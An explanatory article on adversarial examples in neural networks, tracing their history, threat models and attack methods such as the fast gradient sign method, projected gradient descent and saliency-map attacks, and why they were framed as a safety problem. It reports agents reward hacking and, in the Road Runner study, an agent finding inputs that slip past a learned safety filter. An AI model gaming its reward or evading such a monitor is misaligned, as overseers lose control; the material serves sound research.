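# Adversarial examples in neural networks as a safety concern: what was known in 2016 and what has been settled since

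## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, or built from scratch, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), began as a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then added a faint pattern, something like television static, calculated for that photograph and that network. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

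The added pattern is called the perturbation. In the panda example, it changed no value by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post on common misunderstandings, that the team had changed the network's 32-bit inputs by too little to alter the 8-bit picture printed in the paper. Saving the altered panda as a normal image file would presumably have erased the perturbation.

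### Classifiers, losses and gradients

GoogLeNet is a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a picture, the numbers are the brightnesses of its pixels. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has ten labels and 784 numbers per image (28 rows of 28 pixels). ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the panda example, has 1,000 labels and much larger images. The function's parameters, or weights, determine how it turns the numbers into a label, and a large network has millions of them. The network computes a probability for every label, and the "confidence" in the panda example is the highest of these probabilities.

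The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For the clean panda image, the loss is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. For the altered image, the network assigns 99.3% to "gibbon", which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. During training, the numbers that change are the weights. A computer holds the training images fixed, calculates the gradient with respect to the weights, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. After training, the weights stay fixed and people use the classifier on new inputs, a phase researchers call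 test time, or inference.

The same calculation works for the pixels. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this kind of gradient to study what a network associated with a chosen class, by adjusting an image until that class scored high. An attacker uses it to alter a picture that already has a correct label. The panda's perturbation came from the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step version.

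### Norms and budgets

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. If r is the list of changes, one for each pixel value, two ways of measuring its size recur throughout the literature:

- The max norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single value: max |rᵢ|.
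- The L2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is ordinary Euclidean distance: √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).

Max-norm budgets are often written as fractions of 255, such as 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower a pixel's stored value by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In a colour image, this limit applies separately to each pixel's red, green and blue values. The attacker may change every pixel in the image.

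A change can be small in one norm and large in the other. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 8/255 gives a change with a max norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 0.88. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a change with a norm of 1 in both. The two changes are nearly the same size in L2, but the second is 32 times larger in the max norm.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues against using L2 distance for images. With the 1s left out, the closest pair of different MNIST digits by L2 distance was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 farther, by 4.8, but left it a 4. By the max norm, the noise is the smaller change, as it should be, at 0.3 compared with 1.0 for the pair. This matters because experimenters use the perturbation budget so that they can assume an altered image keeps its original label, without asking a person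 to check each one. That assumption fails if the budget is large enough to turn one digit into another.

### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model. In *Breaking things is easy*, a blog post from December 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow defined a threat model as a formal set of assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. They noted that most machine learning developers had worked with a very weak threat model, in which there was no opponent.

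Attackers differ first in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Goodfellow gives the example of a face-recognition lock, where an intruder has to pass for somebody with access and gains nothing from looking like a random stranger. Most papers on deep networks use "targeted" in this sense, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls these attacks "error-specific" and uses "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users.

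Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients exactly. Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst case, useful for finding how far a system's performance could fall. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, but *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) reports that most of the literature on adversarial examples counts these attacks as black-box. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system, as Biggio and Roli point out. For example, anyone attacking an image network knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows roughly what its training pictures showed.

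Finally, an attacker who can tamper with the training data before or during training can poison the model, so that it learns the wrong weights. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrate this with a story in which Professor Moriarty arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive a distinctive pair of boots, waits until the police associate them with Holmes, and then commits a crime wearing a second pair. An adversarial example doesn't require access to the training data, because the attacker changes only the input after the weights are fixed.

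### From spam filters to image networks

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, studied spam. They call the 2014 starting date given in many papers on deep networks a misconception. Goodfellow also traced the subject to the 2004 paper in a 2016 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*.

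Dalvi and colleagues described filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more likely it is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains only if the message gets through, so the best move is the lowest-cost change that brings the total below the filter's threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called this the "minimum cost camouflage". If the spammer can only add words, and every word costs the same, the spammer can easily find it by adding the words with the lowest scores first.

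They tested this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, built to anticipate this strategy, missed only 93. However, its designers knew the spammer's costs, and the spammer was still writing messages to get past the first filter, of which he had full knowledge. The following year, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and gave algorithms for reverse-engineering a linear one.

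Adding up word scores suits a linear filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, needed something more general, and used the gradient. Suppose a classifier computes a score g(x) and flags a file x as malicious when the score is positive. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, their attack solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

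where d is a distance suited to the task and d_max plays the part of the budget. It takes small steps down the gradient, and whenever a step goes outside the permitted region it moves back to the edge. The goal was a confident mistake. A file that only just crossed the boundary would be caught again as soon as the defender adjusted the threshold.

Their main test used malware in PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 keywords. The attack could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. A linear support vector machine, which multiplies each count by a weight and sums the results, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions when set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the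 descent stalls. The attack worked much better against neural networks with an extra term that made each file more similar to legitimate ones.

The team also made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, but did not require the change to the image to be hard to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) added that requirement and introduced the term "adversarial example". Goodfellow, a co-author, says he coined the term while helping to write the paper, and regards the two 2013 projects as concurrent work. Serban and colleagues also see a change of subject at this point, from attacks mostly on security systems, such as spam and virus detectors, to the question of whether any application of machine learning was secure.

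Szegedy and colleagues were testing an assumption that most people in computer vision took for granted, namely that a tiny change to a correctly classified picture leaves its label alone. For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. This is a white-box, targeted attack. It has no fixed budget because it minimises the size of the change.

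Solving the problem exactly is hard, since the condition f(x + r) = l is all or nothing and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so lowering it moves the network's output towards l. The constant c sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. For a given c, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves and keeps each variable within limits. They then searched over c for a small change that still produced the label l. If the loss were convex, with a single valley, this method would find the smallest such change. Neural network losses are not convex, so the changes it finds may be larger than necessary.

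Even so, the changes were very small. For every network and image tested, the paper reports an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled altered pictures of various things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

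The MNIST experiments compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. One small network misread only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Across the six models tested, the average distortion needed ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. The model that needed 0.14 had a heavy penalty on large weights and misread a fifth of the unaltered test digits, so its extra resistance was of little use. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times the size of the typical perturbation, made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left accuracy at 51%. Noise of 0.1, also larger than most of the perturbations, caused no errors in the two ordinary neural networks. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size, and "Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests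 that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

### Fooling images

A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced what they called "fooling images", which looked like abstract patterns or nothing recognizable but which a neural network still labeled confidently. Szegedy's images, by contrast, looked normal and got the wrong label.

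An evolutionary algorithm produced the images. It picks an image from a population, mutates it at random, and keeps the result if the network's confidence in some class is higher than for any earlier image. On MNIST, for each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that a network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, when the algorithm mutated pixels one by one, median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. An encoding that tends to produce symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Many of those pictures contained a fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, and people could often spot it once they knew the label.

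In his post on misunderstandings, Goodfellow distinguished an adversarial example, which starts from a real input with a correct label, from a fooling image, which belongs to a "rubbish class" and should get no label at all. By 2018 he preferred to call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, with no need for a clean original or a small change, and he acknowledged that the field had no agreed definition. Most of the experiments that followed Szegedy's still used the narrow form, a labelled picture plus a bounded perturbation, because it is easy to score automatically.

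Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make an MNIST network resistant to fooling images by adding a class for them and retraining the network with examples. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but when they ran the evolutionary algorithm again, it produced new ones that worked. This continued through many rounds of retraining.

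## Why was it treated as a safety problem around 2016?

Between 2016 and early 2017, researchers gave several reasons for treating adversarial examples as a safety problem, and not all of them meant the same thing by safety. Some feared attacks on products that people relied on. Others thought similar errors could cause harm without an attacker, or saw adversarial examples as a small, testable case of the larger problem of machine-learning systems doing things their designers did not intend.

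### Attacks on deployed systems

By October 2016, when Goodfellow lectured at Berkeley, deep networks had matched human performance at recognising objects and faces, reading addresses and solving CAPTCHAs. He listed several practical attacks in which researchers had fooled networks that detect malware, systems that received altered images only through a camera, and classifiers trained through online services from Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

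Goodfellow described scenarios for cars under the title "Hypothetical Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles". A confusing object could put a car out of service. The car could harm someone outside if its software mistook an adversarial input for open space on the road, or harm its passengers if the software mistook one for navigable road. OpenAI's February 2017 blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* described a stop sign altered with stickers or paint so that a car would read it as a "yield" sign. Neither Goodfellow nor OpenAI reported an attack on an actual car.

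How much harm an error can do depends on what the system controls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) pointed out that a system that only makes recommendations to people, such as a speech system, can usually do only limited harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. The paper also described a general trend towards more autonomy. Concern about attacks in 2016 therefore rested partly on a forecast of where neural networks would be used a few years later.

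### A small case of a larger problem

OpenAI also chose this problem because researchers could address it in the short term. Its post called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that was hard enough to need a serious research effort. According to the post, the usual worry in AI safety was how to ensure that agents far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. Nobody had such an agent to experiment on, but anyone could use cleverhans, a free software library by Goodfellow and Papernot, to attack a model of their own. The year before, Amodei and colleagues had also looked for problems that were ready for experiments, because they thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation.

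Adversarial examples were easy to study, and OpenAI argued that they were also relevant to the harder problem because the two were similar. A classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" is a simple algorithm, yet it already behaves in ways its designers don't intend. OpenAI concluded that researchers should learn to fix this in simple algorithms first.

The post cited two new papers that extended the evidence to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called an agent observes a state (in a video game, the latest frames on the screen), takes an action, and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for each state, to raise the total reward over time.

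In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked trained policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of three standard algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C), they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Every policy took the last four frames as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1.

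A game frame has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the trained policy's preferred action instead, assuming that the policy plays well. They then used the gradient to change the frame so that the policy would be less likely to choose that action. A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest estimated future reward, and a tiny change to the input almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, they converted DQN's estimates into probabilities, which vary smoothly.

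In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 (a max-norm limit) cut the agent's score by half or more. Scores tended to fall most for DQN policies. The team also tried limiting the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm), which lets an attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. At the same ε, the total allowed for an input of this size is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. This version did the most damage for a given ε, and in one Pong example it added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations made for one policy also worked on others trained for the same game, though less well, and even less well if the other policy was trained with a different algorithm.

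The attacker in these experiments changes the pixel values passed from the game to the network. Saving the frame as an ordinary picture would erase a change of 0.001, just as it would erase the panda's perturbation. Huang and colleagues suggested that strategically placed paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they didn't test this, and paint would have to change the image much more.

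Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, went after an agent that was still learning. Their target was a DQN playing Pong. After each action, a DQN moves its estimate for that action towards

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the training program refreshes at intervals. Since the target depends on how Q̂ reads the next state, someone who can alter that state can influence what the agent learns.

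The attacker in their threat model can change the pixels, within a limit, but not the score or the network. He knows the network's input format and reward function but not its architecture. Before the game starts, he trains his own agent to play the way he wants the target to play, and sets up a replica of the target with random weights. Then, at every step, he computes a perturbation that makes the replica's copy of Q̂ give the highest value to the action his agent would take, shows the altered state to the target, and trains the replica on the same experience. He relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. He must make each change before the target observes the state.

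Behzadan and Munir report that their experiments showed the attack to be feasible. They worried that an attacker could make an autonomous drone crash by manipulating what it learns about avoiding obstacles. The attack also makes the distinction between adversarial examples and poisoning less clear. An image classifier usually learns from a fixed set of pictures, but a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its training data as it acts, so a perturbed frame can become part of that data.

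These results showed that the weakness was not limited to classifiers. They are weaker evidence about agents whose goals differ from what their designers intended. When a perturbed frame makes a Pong agent move its paddle down, the natural explanation is that the agent has misread the screen, and its training objective of winning points may be exactly what the designers wanted.

### Accidents, attacks and learned rewards

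Fooling a car or a Pong-playing program is a deliberate act by an outsider. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It listed security, meaning what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, among related problems outside its main subject, along with privacy and fairness. A footnote separates security problems, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition system, from abuse of machine learning, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" system to break into websites.

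The main part of the paper nevertheless discusses adversarial examples, in its treatment of reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an agent obtains a high reward in a way that satisfies the reward's formal definition but defeats its purpose. In the running example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes closes its eyes. Under "Abstract Rewards", Amodei and colleagues observe that a sophisticated reward will have to refer to abstract concepts, which may have to be learned from data by neural networks, and that these networks are vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples". A learned reward function over many dimensions might have abnormally high values along at least one of them, which an agent could exploit.

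Suppose a network takes a picture of the office and outputs a cleanliness score, which the robot receives as its reward. An attacker would search for a picture that gets a high score without showing a clean office. Training the robot is also a search for situations with high scores. If some odd arrangement of objects makes the network give a high score to a dirty office, the robot may come across it without anyone intending harm, and training will then reinforce whatever the robot did to get there. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the learning system has, in some sense, "an adversarial relationship with its reward function".

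"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed adversarial training, changes of architecture, and networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights as remedies under the heading "Counterexample Resistance". It described these as of limited use on their own, since adversarial counterexamples are only one form of reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot whose network could not be fooled about the state of the office could still make messes to earn more reward for cleaning them up.

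The subject was also hard to classify in other research agendas. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey that Richard Mallah prepared for a conference in January 2017, lists it as "Counterexample Resistance" under reward hacking and again as "Adversarial ML" under security, and cross-references the two entries. Mallah explained that the issue becomes one of security when outside parties supply the test or production data.

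Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argued for a closer connection in his essay *Security and Alignment*. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him recommending security as a good source of near-term analogies to the problems of advanced AI. He reasoned that an adversary would probably engineer any serious failure before it arose naturally. If he is right, studying attacks can reveal potential accidents early. But an error that an attacker can cause won't necessarily arise by accident. Normal camera use is unlikely to add the panda's carefully calculated static to a photograph. That kind of error becomes an accident risk only if something other than an attacker is searching for it, as a reward-seeking agent might.

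Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) produced an example of such a search in *Trial without Error*, although they had set out to test whether an agent could learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and used it in place of the person while the agent continued to learn at full speed.

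In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In Pong, it also stopped an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because it has a well-known loophole. An agent that dies at the right moment can replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped agents from doing this in the usual way, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, however, the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene, presumably because its training data contained nothing like that position. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

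Saunders and colleagues described the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples against the Blocker. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues had feared, except that the agent exploited a learned safety filter rather than a learned reward. The inputs that fooled the Blocker were ordinary game frames from an unfamiliar part of the screen, not subtle perturbations, and a person would easily have seen the danger. The failures were also partly due to mislabeled training data. After the team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find the errors in a learned filter. It provides little evidence about whether the tiny pixel changes in most attack papers matter for accidents, which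 critics later questioned.

### Ruling out rare disasters

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human labour their method needs. The time a person must spend is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see in training, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that careful would have taken 110 days of labelling. The safer a system already is, the longer people have to wait to see it fail, and one of the remedies they suggested was to seek out catastrophes deliberately.

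Christiano had proposed a general version of this in May 2016. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A good average score on test data gives little protection against such events, because a system can score very well and still make a rare, disastrous error. His proposal uses adversarial examples as a training tool and does not assume a malicious attacker.

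In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle, for instance a person who checks the system's quality, can decide whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle is available during training and can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, but there is no time to consult it while the agent is acting. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped. The plausibility condition rules out cases that would be unfair to the system, as the perturbation budget does for images.

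Christiano assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. With unlimited use of the oracle, training is then simple:

1. Before each real episode, run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and start the search again.
3. When no catastrophe turns up, go ahead with the real episode.

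A competent learner must eventually finish this process, because it learns something from each failure and has only a limited amount to learn. But the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Even if the agent could receive only one of two observations at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰.

He therefore suggested replacing the exhaustive search with a second learning system, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, the two play games until the adversary has failed N times in a row to cause a catastrophe. The adversary receives a reward of −1 each time it fails. When it succeeds, it receives +1 and the agent receives −1 on that transcript. He hoped that if a skilled adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. His essay *Red teams* describes much the same procedure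 with a team of attackers who try to construct a believable situation in which the system fails disastrously.

Christiano did not think adversarial training could work on its own, although he hoped that researchers could combine it with other techniques. He also worried that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looked harmless to a human oracle, so he wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. Nguyen and colleagues had given another reason for doubt when they tried and failed to make a digit classifier resistant to fooling images by retraining it.

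The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, set a similarly strict standard in its 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. A method that was right 95% of the time would not be enough, even if its confidence matched its accuracy. They preferred a classifier that detects when its training data leave the answer open and then asks a person. They cited the papers on the panda and on fooling images as evidence that neural networks are too confident to do this by default.

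Six years later, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested Christiano's idea in a project he had proposed to them, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They used a language model that continued short pieces of fan fiction, and arbitrarily counted a new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and rejected those that seemed to introduce an injury. People acted as the oracle by labelling the examples. They also acted as the adversary, because the team had tried and failed to train a language model for that role.

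Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then put it through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, the language model GPT-3 wrote 12,514 paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 more passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the injury score.

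Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it, although the last figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67). The remaining failures also seemed milder to the researcher who rated them, though the sample was only ten per classifier. The worst sampled failure of the original classifier was a line of dialogue revealing that a character had lost a hand. The worst for the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife that implied a character's father had died.

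These times may understate how hard the filter was to fool in actual use, because contractors could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%, whereas the filter in use rejected anything above about 0.2%. At that threshold, it rejected around a quarter of harmless passages, but readers judged the stories that got through to be about as good as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, so the program could try another sentence when one was rejected. A self-driving car has fewer alternatives when it has to decide whether the road ahead is clear.

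Ordinary testing could not detect the improvement. Of 100,033 fresh passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Searching for adversarial examples was more informative, but the results depended on who was searching. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they constructed more blatant failures than the contractors had, including direct injuries, partly because they tried different tricks. A contractor's failure to break the classifier was therefore weak evidence that it was safe.

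## How were adversarial examples computed?

How much a failed attack proves depends on how well the attacker searched. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 method searched carefully but slowly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reported that, on a laptop, the method took more than 4 seconds per image for one digit classifier and more than 50 seconds for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Over the next three years, researchers made attacks first much faster and then stronger. They also differed over what an attacker should keep small: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the change, or the number of pixels changed.

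### The fast gradient sign method

The method behind the panda example needs only one gradient. It treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function near the input. If J(x) is the loss for the correct label, g = ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input and η is the perturbation, then for small changes

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible without moving any value by more than ε. Since the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is ηᵢ = −ε. Putting these choices together gives

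η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The direction in which each pixel changes depends only on the sign of its gradient component. A pixel that barely affects the loss changes by as much as one that affects it strongly, because a max-norm budget limits each pixel separately. The estimated loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

For example, a logistic model with three features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. With weights (2, −3, 1.5), no bias term and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the score is 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this into a 56% probability of "yes". If "yes" is correct, the attacker raises the loss by lowering the score. When each feature can change by at most 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the two features with positive weights and adds 0.1 to the one with a negative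 weight, which gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1.5) = 0.65, to −0.40, and the probability of "yes" falls to 40%, so the model answers "no".

No other change within the budget would lower the score more, because the score is linear in the features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that the method is exact for logistic regression. In its test, a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25.

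The method is only an approximation for models with more layers, but it still worked well. With the same budget on all ten MNIST digits, a softmax classifier (the many-class version of logistic regression) had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

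A budget of 0.25 lets every pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white, which is clearly visible. The paper defends this budget because MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. The panda, with a budget of 0.007, is better evidence that the method can work with invisible changes, but it is only one image.

### Many small steps

The straight-line estimate gets worse the farther the attacker moves from the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore replaced the single step with a series of small ones and recalculated the gradient after each:

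x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ))).

The Clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The step size α was 1, so each step changed a value by one brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16, a few more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

The objective, as in the one-step method, is the highest loss within a fixed max-norm limit. On ImageNet, however, raising the loss on the correct label can produce an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and his co-authors wanted bigger mistakes, so they also targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image. This version subtracts the sign of the gradient to lower the loss on that label.

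"Adversarial examples in the physical world" tested all three attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, using the 50,000 validation images. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy with a budget of 2 levels. Accuracy then changed little up to about 32 levels and approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than the one-step method for budgets below 48, and the least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even with a small budget. In a further test, each attack was applied to 102 random images with a budget of 8 levels. The network had classified between 73% and 79% of these images correctly before the changes. Its accuracy fell to 30.4% under the one-step attack, 26.5% under the basic iterative attack and 0% under the least-likely-class attack.

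This procedure is close to what most researchers now call projected gradient descent, or PGD. "Projected" refers to the clipping that returns the image to the permitted region after each step. The later version usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points in case one search gets stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein called PGD the most popular white-box attack. They found that its success depends heavily on the step size and that the loss often levels off after a few steps. Surviving 1,000 steps of PGD may therefore be little better evidence of a model's robustness than surviving 50.

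### Changing only a few pixels

Both gradient-sign methods change nearly every pixel slightly. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) instead tried to change as few pixels as possible, while allowing large changes to each. The number of altered pixels is called the L0 norm of the change. Minimising it suits inputs such as malware files, where an attacker can't adjust every feature freely.

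Their attack calculates the rate at which each pixel changes the network's output for every label. It uses these rates to build a "saliency map" of the pixels that would most raise the output for a chosen wrong label t and lower the others. For a pair of pixels, let α be the combined rate at which brightening them raises the output for t, and β the combined rate at which brightening them raises the outputs for all other labels. Among pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attack picks the one with the largest −αβ. It turns both pixels fully white, recalculates the map and repeats until the network classifies the image as t or the attack reaches a limit on altered pixels.

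The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels both raise the target output and lower the others. In an example from the paper, brightening one pixel raises the target output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others slightly, at 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the others at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target, at 0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair easily does, with combined rates of α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the others.

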